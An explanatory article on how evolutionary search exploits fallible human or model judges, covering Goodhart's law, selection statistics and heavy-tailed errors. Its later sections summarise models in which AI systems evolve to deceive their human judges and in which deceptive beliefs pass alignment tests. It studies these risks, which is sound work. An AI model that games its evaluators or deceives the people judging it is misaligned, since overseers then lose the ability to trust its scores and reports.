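# How evolutionary search exploits human judgement used as its fitness function

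## Evolutionary search with a judge in place of a measurement

Evolutionary search finds good designs, programs or texts by repeated trial and selection. A computer scores a population of candidates, then copies the high scorers more often than the rest, making small random changes to the copies. After enough rounds, the whole population descends from high scorers. The fitness function is the rule that determines how often each candidate is copied. In most engineering work it is a measurement, such as metres walked or tests passed. Some qualities can't be measured, so a person or a model, called the judge, scores the candidates instead. Candidates that only look good to the judge are then copied along with those that are good.

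The procedure does not depend on biology. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution can happen wherever replication, variation and selection come together, and that a computer can supply all three by copying a data structure, changing some of its elements, and keeping some copies over others.

### One round of the search

Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, bred simulated soft robots in a population of only 30. Each robot is a body of square blocks on a seven-by-seven grid. Its genome is a list of what fills each square: nothing, a rigid block, a soft block, or a block that expands and contracts either horizontally or vertically. For the moving blocks, the list also holds a number that sets their timing. The first generation consists of 30 random lists.

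A simulator runs each robot for 600 time steps. The program then draws two robots at random, the judge picks the better one, and the winner becomes a parent. The program repeats this until it has 30 parents. Each robot enters two of these 30 contests on average, so one that always wins becomes a parent about twice, while one that always loses leaves no descendants. This difference reflects the scheme's selection pressure, meaning how strongly a higher score raises the number of descendants.

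Children inherit their parents' lists, with some variation. In 5% of cases two parents exchange part of their lists, and each entry has a 1% chance of changing at random to another permitted value. The children form the next generation, and the cycle runs for 50 generations.

The judge here was a small vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Miyazaki and colleagues asked it which of two robots moved more "adorably", or in other runs more "weirdly", "solemnly", "dynamically" or "motionlessly". The rest of the search method would work just as well with a physical measurement in place of the judge.

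### Measurements can reward the wrong thing too

Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, used measurements in the best-known work of this kind. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) is a video of the project, which tested several hundred simulated creatures at a time on tasks such as swimming or moving over land. Each creature was built of jointed blocks. The most successful survived, and the program copied, combined and mutated their genes to make the next population.

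Lehman and colleagues recount that Sims scored creatures moving over land by their average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or move like snakes, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which the fall turns into speed, so these creatures scored well even though they could not walk. Some also somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed the problem by letting each body settle under gravity before he began measuring its speed.

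This kind of fix doesn't always work. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced static towers, which scored well without moving. He changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. The search then produced creatures with a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Judging by the scores, some of them had improved on earlier jumps nearly tenfold, and Krcah had to watch them to see that they weren't jumping.

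Lehman and colleagues blame experimenters for overestimating how accurately a number reflects the success they have in mind, and add that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the behaviour the experimenter wanted. Sims and Krcah at least had the advantage of written rules, which a judge doesn't have. Once they saw the odd behaviour, they could work out which clause had allowed it and rewrite it.

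### Why designers turn to judges

Designers accept this because for many purposes they have nothing better. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on interactive evolution, in which a person does the scoring or selecting. He argued that human evaluation is difficult or impossible to write as an explicit function. One of his examples is lighting a computer-generated scene, where most people can tell good lighting from bad but few have the skill to create good lighting. Researchers had applied interactive evolution to music, industrial design and the fitting of hearing aids.

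The simplest kind of judge is a person choosing directly, and it also takes the most human effort. People tire, and Takagi put the normal limit at 10 or 20 generations. He also described the alternative of building a model of the person's preferences and using it in the search, but he doubted that anyone could model a personal preference perfectly.

A reward model is the current form of that alternative. People compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and mark the one they prefer. Training adjusts the model until it tends to give the preferred output the higher score. The model can then score any number of new outputs without further human judgements. Its scores are predictions of preference, learned from a limited set of comparisons, so they can be wrong even where the people it imitates would judge correctly.

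Using a general language model takes less work, since the designer only has to write the criterion into a prompt. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), which describes an artwork made this way, stresses that the method needs no overall cost function, only local decisions, usually between two candidates. Miyazaki and colleagues had their model describe each robot's shape frame by frame, define what "adorably" means for motion, and then choose. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, applied the idea to software and written text. They contrast it with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems in which a language model varies computer programs and an automatic test scores the results. Such a test is an objective check, meaning that its result depends on what the candidate does and not on anyone's opinion of it.

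A model's verdicts can steer a population. Miyazaki and colleagues measured how varied their robots were by counting the positions at which two genomes differed and averaging over all pairs. When parents were chosen at random, the average fell to 33.9 by the last generation through chance alone. When the model chose them using any of the five words, it fell below 20. Robots from the last generation also beat robots from the first more often than they lost, but the model that had done the selecting also judged these contests, so the result shows only that the search produced robots the model preferred. It is less clear whether the model's preferences match the meanings of the words. "Weirdly" and "dynamically" both led to bodies with large, expanding movements, and the researchers suspect that the model breaks such words down into criteria of its own. When human participants replaced the model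 as judge, their individual choices only partly agreed with the model's, although the resulting bodies and movements showed similar tendencies.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined it in a paper on monetary management for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography lists that paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a passage reproduced in *Embedded Agency* (2019). He had in mind regularities that linked the money supply to the wider economy. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin gave the law its best-known form, "When a measure becomes a target,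 it ceases to be a good measure", and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

Goodhart's law, as usually stated, does not specify how bad the damage will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies to a search that relies on a judge depends largely on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

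### Noise, constant bias and errors that candidates can trigger

Judges make random errors, called judge noise, that depend on the occasion rather than the candidate. Someone who has listened to forty melodies will score the forty-first differently than they would have when fresh. A mediocre melody that catches the listener in a good mood leaves more descendants than it should, but they don't inherit that advantage, so their scores tend to drop back in the next round. Noise therefore wastes effort without pushing the population in a consistent direction. Takagi considered fluctuation in human scoring unavoidable, but cited simulations in which fluctuations measured in real people had little influence on the search.

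A systematic error can behave like noise if it depends on the circumstances of a comparison, such as which robot is in the top row, because offspring don't inherit those circumstances. Miyazaki and colleagues showed their model two robots one above the other, then swapped the rows and asked again. They accepted a verdict only if it favoured the same robot both times. When they compared the first and last generations for "adorably", inconsistent verdicts were nearly as common as wins for the later robots.

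Constant bias is an error of the same size for every candidate. A lenient judge who adds two points to every score will still prefer the same candidate in any pair, so the contests described above have the same results as under a strict judge. The bias can matter in other schemes, such as one that gives each candidate descendants in proportion to its score. There, a candidate with 2 points gets twice as many descendants as a candidate with 1, but if the judge adds 10 points to both, it gets only about 9% more. The search still favours better candidates, but it slows down. The final scores are also too high, which misleads anyone who planned to stop at a pass mark.

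The damaging errors are those caused by a candidate's own features. Answer length is a standard example. Informative answers are often long, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that selecting strongly for high scores then makes answers longer without making them better. Suppose a short answer is worth 6 points and a padded one is worth 5, but the judge adds 2 points for padding. The padded answer wins 7 to 6. Averaging ten judgements doesn't change the result, because the padding earns the same 2 extra points each time. If descendants inherit the padding, the next generation will contain more of it.

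A candidate's appearance is the set of inheritable features that raise its judged score in this way without making it better at its job. Its capability is how well it does the job, whether or not the judge can see it. Selection therefore acts on a judged score that mixes capability with appearance and noise.

Zhao and colleagues list a preference for longer outputs among the known biases of language-model judges, and warn that a search could produce solutions that merely cater to such biases. They also class both the biases and random variation as noise, which is unhelpful here because repeated scoring corrects only the random variation. Removing the feature that triggers a bias works better, if the designer has thought of it. Miyazaki and colleagues, for example, drew every robot in the same red so that the colours of different blocks could not sway the model.

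### Misleading candidates without intent

Goodhart's law can apply to evolutionary search even though the candidates don't try to raise their scores. A robot genome, for example, is a list of numbers and has no intention of making the robot seem adorable. But a feature will tend to spread if candidates differ in it, descendants inherit it, and it raises the score. The law is usually associated with people who respond to a target, such as a bank that finds a way round a rule or a teacher who drills pupils for the exam.

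Lehman and colleagues' collection includes an extreme case from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to climb again. The test environment always presented the same inputs, and the surviving organisms were ones that stopped replicating when they received them. After Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria eventually had to track replication rates along each line of descent. Each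 step needed only random mutation and a filter that removed whatever it caught, although the result looks like cunning.

The same argument can apply to people, even though they have intentions. The best-known case is *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), by Smaldino and McElreath. In their simulation, as *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes it, selection acts on whole laboratories, and rewarding publications lowers research quality whatever individual researchers intend. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* explains that if careers depend on publication volume, higher volume goes with less rigour, and successful scientists pass on their methods, then methods get worse even if nobody changes their behaviour strategically.

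"Deception", applied to candidates in a search, accordingly means causing a judge to overrate them, with no intention implied. (Evolutionary computation has a separate technical use of the word: a problem is "deceptive" when following the score leads away from the solution.)

Human judgement can still be a useful fitness function. When someone breeds pictures to hang on their own wall, their opinion is nearly the goal itself, so the search has little to exploit. The risk is greater when the opinion stands in for something the judge can't fully see, such as whether a program is safe to run or an answer is true. Even then, capability may keep rising. In a simple model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), fitness is the sum of independent contributions from capability and deception, and evolution increases both. A judge's fallibility is therefore not enough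 to predict a bad outcome. We also need to know when selection by judgement yields appearance instead of capability, and how much harder one can select before it does.

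## The statistics of selecting on judged quality

Whether selection by judgement raises capability depends on how capability and judged score vary together among the candidates. Let C stand for a candidate's capability, A for its appearance and E for judge noise, all counted in points on the judge's scale. The judged score J is their sum:

J = C + A + E

The person running the search sees only J. Copies inherit C and A from their parent, while E takes a new random value with each judgement.

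### The gain from one round

The Price equation, a general result in evolutionary theory, gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, whose main theorem concerns programs that design their own successors, derives the equation by weighting each type of candidate by its share of the offspring and subtracting the old average. For a trait z and a fitness f, meaning the number of descendants a candidate leaves, the result is

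change in average z = cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to offspring

where f̄ is the average fitness. "Cov" is short for covariance, which is positive if candidates with more than the average of one quantity tend to have more than the average of the other, and negative if they tend to have less. The covariance term is the effect of selection. The other term is the effect of mutation, and counts each parent once per offspring.

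Suppose the search keeps the top tenth of candidates by judged score and copies each survivor ten times. The selection term, which is the gain in capability, then equals the average capability z of the survivors minus that of the whole population.

Two assumptions make this easy to calculate. The first is joint normality, which means that C, A and E each follow a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them. Average capability then changes linearly with judged score, with slope cov(C,J)/σ_J². (σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and its square is the variance.) The second is faithful copying, which means that offspring have exactly their parent's capability and appearance, so the mutation term is zero.

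The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the survivors' average score exceeds the population's. Survivors therefore outscore the average candidate by iσ_J points, and multiplying by the slope gives a capability gain of i × cov(C,J)/σ_J. Noise has no connection with capability, so cov(C,J) is just the variance of capability plus its covariance with appearance:

ΔC = i(σ_C² + cov(C,A))/σ_J

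The gain in appearance has the same form, with σ_A² in place of σ_C². Noise enters only through σ_J, which it makes larger.

Keeping the top 10% of a normal population gives i = 1.755. If capability has a standard deviation of 1 point, one round has the following effects.

| What the score contains besides capability | Change in capability | Change in appearance | Change in average judged score |
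|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.76 | 0 | +1.76 |
| Noise, σ_E = 2 | +0.78 | 0 | +0.78 |
| Appearance, σ_A = 2, uncorrelated with capability | +0.78 | +3.14 | +3.92 |
| Appearance, σ_A = 2, correlation of −0.6 with capability | −0.22 | +3.05 | +2.83 |

When appearance is uncorrelated with capability, it accounts for four-fifths of the improvement in judged score, but capability still rises. At a correlation of −0.6, capability falls while the average judged score still rises by 2.83 points, so anyone following only the scores would see progress.

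### When capability falls

Capability falls when σ_C² + cov(C,A) is negative. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so this happens when the correlation is below −σ_C/σ_A, which is −0.5 in the example. Because no correlation can be lower than −1, capability can fall in this way only if appearance varies more than capability does.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* arrives at the same numerator for normally distributed quantities. It proves that the goal keeps rising as the pass mark rises, provided the goal has a larger variance than the discrepancy between goal and measure. It also argues that a negative covariance helps the goal, because a candidate with a given high score must have enough capability to offset the poor appearance that tends to come with it. This holds only under the same condition, because if appearance varies more than capability,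 a very high score is better explained by strong appearance, which tends to come with weak capability.

In the example with a correlation of −0.6, the judged score is misleading from the start, because its correlation with capability is −0.12 before any selection. A designer could discover this by measuring capability directly in a sample of candidates, even if doing so in every round is impractical. But the sample would need a few hundred candidates to distinguish such a weak correlation from zero.

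### Effort spent on show

A negative correlation arises when capability and appearance draw on the same limited resource, such as a contractor's hours or the words in an answer of fixed length. Suppose each candidate has a total effort T and spends S of it on show. The rest goes into the job, so C = T − S. Each unit of show adds k points of appearance, so A = kS. If T and S vary independently, then

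cov(C,J) = variance of T − (k − 1) × variance of S

Differences in total effort help the search, because candidates with more effort do the job better and score higher. Differences in how candidates divide their effort harm it if k is above 1, meaning that a unit of effort earns more points when spent on show than on the job. The falling case in the table has k = 3⅓, with standard deviations of 0.8 for total effort and 0.6 for effort spent on show.

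Early in a search, candidates may waste much of their effort, which leaves room to improve both the work and how good it looks. Once selection has removed the wasteful candidates, those that remain are more likely to differ in how they divide their effort between the two. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites trade-offs of this kind as a reason why extreme optimisation of an imperfect score can reduce what the designer wants, and refers to a model of limited resources by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), the lesson of that model is that leaving some of our preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic when the AI uses resources optimally.

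Selection itself also creates a negative correlation between capability and appearance. Among the top 10% in the uncorrelated example, the correlation is about −0.63, because a candidate weak in one had to be strong in the other to be selected. This effect alone can't turn the gain into a loss, because selecting by score doesn't change the slope of capability on score. If the slope was positive in the whole population, it is still positive among the survivors.

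### How the balance shifts over many rounds

In the table, noise reduces the gain in capability as much as uncorrelated appearance with the same spread does. But the noisy contest's survivors lose their average of 3.14 points of luck in the next generation, whereas the 3.14 points of extra appearance remain and the next round adds more.

Averaging 16 independent scores of each candidate cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 2 to 0.5, which raises the gain in capability from 0.78 to 1.57. If the same variation in scores comes from the candidates' appearance instead, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the gain stays at 0.78.

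The mix of capability and appearance in each round's gain can change as the search goes on. When the two are uncorrelated, their gains are in the ratio of their variances, which is 4 to 1 in favour of appearance in the example. Selection uses up variation, and mutation has to replace it. Few changes will improve a design that is already good at its job, so useful variation in capability becomes scarce. Appearance may stay easy to improve, since it is usually easy to make an answer longer or more flattering. If the standard deviation of capability halves to 0.5 while that of appearance stays at 2, capability gains 0.21 points a round and appearance gains 3.41, a ratio of 16 to 1.

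The correlation below which capability falls also moves, from −0.5 to −0.25. With the same judge and a constant correlation of −0.3, a search at first gains 0.36 points of capability a round, but loses 0.05 points a round after the variation in capability has halved.

Imperfect copying can cause a decline even without a trade-off. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* points out that most biological mutations reduce fitness, so the mutation term in the Price equation is usually negative. Suppose copying errors lower capability by 0.3 points a round. Capability still rises while selection adds 0.78 points a round, but it falls once selection adds only 0.21.

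### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures by what breaks the statistical link between a goal and its measure. It describes a "regulator" who permits only options that score above some threshold, and mentions evolutionary selection as another form of the same selection pressure, in which each generation's options depend on those selected in the last.

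**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its error. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model is a goal plus normally distributed error, which matches the example with uncorrelated appearance. In that example, the top tenth score 3.92 points above average but are only 0.78 points more capable. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Someone who knew the variances would credit a high scorer with only a fifth of its excess score. This makes the estimate more accurate, but if every candidate gets the same discount, the ranking is unchanged and the same candidates reproduce.

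**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection moves candidates into a range where the measure and the goal are related differently. One cause is a simplified model that fits ordinary cases but leaves out terms that matter in extreme ones. Another is a real change of regime, as when an instrument reads too low in winds above its design limit. The worked example rules this variant out by assuming joint normality, but a real search can quickly produce candidates unlike those it started with. With uncorrelated appearance, and if mutation keeps restoring the spread, the average score rises by 1.755 of the original standard deviations in each round, so after three rounds it is more than five standard deviations above the first generation's average. A designer who checked the judge only on the first generation has no evidence about its accuracy on candidates like these.

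**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, scores on two tests may be correlated partly because both reward general test-taking skill, and a teacher who trains that skill in everyone weakens the correlation. Sources disagree about whether selecting padded answers counts as causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* classes selection for length as causal. Manheim and Garrabrant restrict the causal variant to interventions, and treat selection under a mistaken causal model as a worse case of the regressional or extremal kind. An evolutionary search selects, but its mutations also resemble small interventions, since a mutation can lengthen an answer without adding information. The gain in capability is the same under either label, because it depends only on the covariances among the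 candidates that mutation produces.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with its own goals. The usual story, which may not be historical, is that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them for the reward. Random mutations have no goals, so nothing in the worked example is adversarial. The variant matters if the candidates, or whoever proposes changes to them, can work out what the judge likes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded it in 2022 because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its curves might not hold for stronger models.

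The case with a correlation of −0.6 doesn't fit this scheme well. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a relationship that collapses under optimisation, but in this case the relationship between score and capability was negative before the search began. The search with a correlation of −0.3 fits better. Its judged score tracks capability at first and stops after selection has changed the population, which is closest to the extremal variant.

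### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculations so far assume bell curves, which make very large errors extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails, so a single day can outweigh months of ordinary trading.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared several kinds of error that are independent of the goal. In one set of cases the goal was spread evenly between 0 and 1, so randomly chosen candidates would average 0.5. With exponentially distributed errors, stricter selection improved the goal up to a point and then made no further difference. With heavy-tailed errors that follow a power law, the average goal of the selected candidates first rose, then fell sharply back towards 0.5. In the power-law case, almost every candidate that passes a very high mark does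 so because of an extremely large error, and such errors are equally likely for good and bad candidates. The selected candidates are therefore, on average, about as good as randomly chosen ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit from the power-law case. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all candidates, keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is almost half the candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They find a much weaker effect for normally distributed errors.

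The highest scorers can be worse than average only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but the tail of the errors gets heavier as candidates get worse. As the pass mark rises, the average goal of those above it falls without limit. An examiner would behave similarly if they marked weak essays correctly on average but very rarely mistook one for a masterpiece. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives another case, in which large errors go mainly to candidates with little of the goal, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. Within that family of distributions, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the damage.

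Kwa and colleagues prove more general results about candidates that score above a pass mark as the mark rises. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, these candidates' average goal value returns to the population average. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, their average goal value grows without limit, provided the goal has no upper bound.

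Whether a judge's errors are independent of true quality matters even when the errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues imagine a judge who scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but makes large, unbiased errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go almost entirely to these middling candidates. As selection gets stricter, the average true quality of the top scorers tends to 1, the upper edge of the middling band, because a better middling candidate needs a smaller error in its favour to score highly. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0, the population average. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops improving quality.

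Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in training language models, which is to penalise the model for departing from the behaviour of its starting version. Kwa and colleagues show that a model could reach any average score, without becoming more useful, by behaving almost exactly as before and very occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score.

To see whether the errors of real judges have heavy or light tails, Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random word fragments, and the larger model to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the result for the larger model on random text was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors in these two models had light tails too. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors were independent of quality, and think this is the likely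 reason *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* still found that heavy optimisation reduced quality.

A designer can rule out enormous errors by bounding the score, for instance by using marks out of ten. Kwa and colleagues note that this causes other problems if extreme outcomes matter. A stock-trading program with a bounded score would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

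### When stronger selection slows the search

In the one-round formula, stronger selection always produces a larger change, because i multiplies everything else. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) shows that stronger selection can slow progress over many rounds, even if the only errors are random noise.

One model of noisy selection has a population of N individuals, each with an inherited genetic value. Each individual is scored on that value plus noise, and the K individuals with the highest scores survive. Each survivor leaves N/K offspring, whose genetic values differ from the parent's by a random mutation. In simulations with 100,000 individuals, reducing K sped up adaptation until K reached a critical value, and reducing it further slowed adaptation.

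Beyond the critical point, the pass mark is so high that only individuals with exceptional luck reach it. The few individuals with the best genetic values mostly have ordinary luck, so they fall short of it. If the search keeps more survivors, it retains those with the best genetic values.

The critical point depends on how large the noise is compared with the mutations. If noise is three times as large, the best K is about the square root of N, or roughly 316 survivors out of 100,000. That figure comes from a formula for very large populations in which noise and mutations follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides. Talyigás and colleagues warn that real populations approach the formula slowly. Simulations with normal distributions behaved similarly. In the Laplace case, if noise is smaller than the mutations, no such optimum exists, and the fastest strategy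 is to keep a small fixed number of survivors however large the population.

Selecting too strongly also reduces diversity. By Talyigás and colleagues' approximation, when noise is three times as large as the mutations, two random individuals share a common ancestor only about three generations back, almost regardless of population size. Later rounds then have less variation in capability to select from, an effect that a single-round calculation leaves out.

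A designer who averages repeated judgements can select harder before luck takes over, but harder selection also makes appearance accumulate faster.

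## Mathematical and simulated models of populations under a fallible judge

The one-round formula predicts the next generation from the covariances in the present one. It can't predict where a search will end up, because selection and mutation keep changing those covariances. A longer forecast needs a model of which candidates can arise, how many descendants each one leaves, and what the judge rewards during the search.

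### Programs that design their own successors

Kenneth Harris of University College London built a model of this kind in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, in which AI systems write the next generation of AI systems. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population tends to stay near a group of similar genomes. But a program that designs its successor may produce something quite unlike itself in one step, and later programs have no particular reason to return to an old design. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in an infinite tree, with branches that lead from each program to the successors it might design and never lead back.

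Humans control only how much computing power a program's descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness. They can't choose which successor the program proposes. A program with fitness 2 that designs one successor 70% of the time and another 30% of the time leaves 1.4 units of the first and 0.6 of the second. Humans may base the amount of computing power on results in a computing task, or they may act as the judge and base it on their own opinion, for example after talking to the program.

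Rewarding good programs doesn't guarantee that later programs will be better. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree in which each program can design only one successor. If every successor is worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero, because humans have no better program to choose.

A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean of the growth factor per generation of all its descendants together. A program with fitness 3 whose descendants all have fitness 1 has an exponent of 1. A program with fitness 1 whose descendants all have fitness 2 has an exponent of 2, and its lineage is larger from the third generation on.

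Biology has a similar effect, known as "survival of the flattest". Harris gives a formula for the growth a fitness peak can sustain when mutation scatters offspring around it. With two inherited traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation sustains a growth factor of 0.76 per generation, because so many offspring land off the peak. A peak half as high but ten times as wide sustains 0.90, so the population on it outgrows the one on the taller peak. Similarly, a way of impressing a judge that survives redesign may outlast one that scores higher but that successors easily lose.

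### Why locked copies drive fitness to its maximum

Harris obtains a guarantee by adding a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed, nonzero probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies. The other successors can be anything. The locked copies keep whatever the search has found in the population, even if all later designs are worse.

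If fitness also has a finite upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that reachable programs attain or approach. The proof is easier to follow with numbers. Let η be 0.1 and let the highest reachable fitness be 3. Choose a bar just below the maximum, say 2.8, and compare two parts of the population:

- **Locked copies above the bar.** Each line of copies grows by a factor of more than 2.8 per generation, and none of its offspring ever leave the archive.
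- **Everything else.** Programs with fitness of 2.8 or less can't grow faster than that. An unlocked program above the bar has a fitness of at most 3, but at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies above the bar. It therefore adds at most 2.7 units to this part of the population.

Because the locked copies above the bar grow faster, they eventually make up almost the whole population. This holds for any bar between 2.7 and 3, so average fitness gets as close to 3 as we like.

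Harris also considers a weaker condition without locking, in which each program has a chance of at least η of producing some successor as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the maximum fitness, or 0.3 in the example, but average fitness can still swing up and down forever.

Without the upper limit, a new program can be so fit that its offspring take over the archive, and most of those offspring can have a fitness of zero. When η is 0.1, this can happen repeatedly, with useless programs making up nearly 90% of the population each time, even though average fitness keeps reaching higher values.

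Harris proves that if the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness is bounded and changes continuously with fitness, the population's expected usefulness converges to the average for programs with maximum fitness, which may be low. For example, if usefulness peaks at a fitness of 2 and declines from there to the maximum of 3, the search passes the most useful programs and settles on worse ones, as in extremal Goodhart. If a single bad program can do unlimited harm, expected usefulness can be terrible even when almost every program has maximum fitness.

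### Capability and deception together

Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one from capability and one from deception of the human judge. Deception here does the same work as appearance in the formula J = C + A. The model makes three assumptions:

- The two contributions add up.
- A program can combine any reachable level of one with any reachable level of the other.
- Successors inherit the two independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely than others to design a capable successor.

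Proposition 7.2 states that with η-locking and bounded fitness, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both converge to their maximum. Harris explains this with a picture that has capability on the horizontal axis and deception on the vertical axis. Because the two combine freely, the reachable programs fill a rectangle. Programs with equal total fitness lie on a diagonal line sloping down to the right, and lines further from the origin have higher totals. The highest line that reaches the rectangle touches it only at the top right corner, where both traits are at their maximum. Since total fitness must converge to the value on that line, the population must converge to that corner.

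Any score that rises with both traits is highest at the top right corner of a rectangle, even if it isn't the sum of their contributions.

The route to the corner can be worse than the corner itself. After t generations, the size of a line of locked copies is proportional to its fitness to the power t. The table shows three programs, each starting with a single locked copy.

| Program | Capability | Deception | Fitness | Copies after 10 generations |
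|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, not deceptive | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1,024 |
| Weak but deceptive | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | about 9,500 |
| Capable and deceptive | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | about 276,000 |

If only the first two programs exist, the weak deceiver outnumbers the capable program by about 9 to 1 after ten generations. Fitness depends only on the total, so an extra half point of capability would have had the same effect as the extra half point from deception. Average capability falls from 1.5 to about 1.1 over the ten generations.

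The decline ends when a program with both traits appears. Even if such programs start at one for every thousand weak deceivers, they outnumber the weak deceivers after 21 generations, and average capability climbs back towards 2. The theorem doesn't cover how long such a program takes to appear, and a designer who stops the search before it does gets the weak deceivers.

### What it takes for deception to displace capability

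Proposition 7.2 shows that rewarding deception produces deception, but capability also reaches its maximum, exactly as it would under an infallible judge. Harris's discussion says that optimising the sum leads to "suboptimal utility and higher deception". The higher deception follows from the proposition, but the suboptimal utility needs a further assumption.

The traits may trade off against each other, for example because effort is limited, as discussed in the previous section. The reachable programs then no longer fill a rectangle. If they fill a quarter-circle of radius 2, a program can have 2 points of capability or 2 of deception, but not both. Total fitness, the sum of the two, is highest where each is about 1.41, so capability settles about 30% below its maximum. Harris's convergence theorem still applies, because it concerns total fitness and doesn't require the traits to be independent.

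Deception can also do harm directly, for example by hiding a fault that someone would otherwise have repaired. If each point of deception removes a point of usefulness, the program in the corner is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to its users, while the program that is capable and not deceptive is worth 2. This harm doesn't require a trade-off in design, because it comes from the deception itself, which the judge still rewards.

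The model is also much simpler than any real population of AI systems. Harris lists several omissions:

- Programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another.
- They don't adapt their designs to what humans do, and humans don't adapt to them.
- Successors never merge code from two parents or reuse parts of earlier systems.

The equations give each program one fixed fitness, so the judge's scores have no noise and the judge never learns. They also track expected amounts, so a good program never dies out through bad luck, as it could in a population of 30 robots.

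Harris provisionally concludes that fitness should be bounded and based on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He expects reward hacking to continue, with programs still scoring well without doing what the designer wanted, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. In the model, an objective check sets the deception term to zero for every program. This removes the reward for deception without penalising it, so deception that is already present or comes with capability can persist. A flaw in the check would take the place of the deception term, and by the same proposition the population would come to exploit that flaw as fully as it could. How well objective checks work in practice has to be tested in trials.

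### A simulation of selection by test score

Harris's theorems describe the limit of an endless process. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated finite populations of AI models to see how much deception they end up with. Each model is a bundle of "beliefs", pieces of information that affect its answers. Every belief has a test signal (its effect on the model's result in an alignment test) and a true value (the good or harm it does in use). A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

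Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness F is the average signal of the activated beliefs. True value does not affect selection. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. A fitness advantage of 0.1 multiplies that chance by 1.1 when β is 1, and by 4.5 when β is 15.

The accuracy of the test is the correlation ρ between signal and true value. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

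1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25% for a worthless test (ρ = 0), about 10% for ρ = 0.8, and zero for a perfect test.

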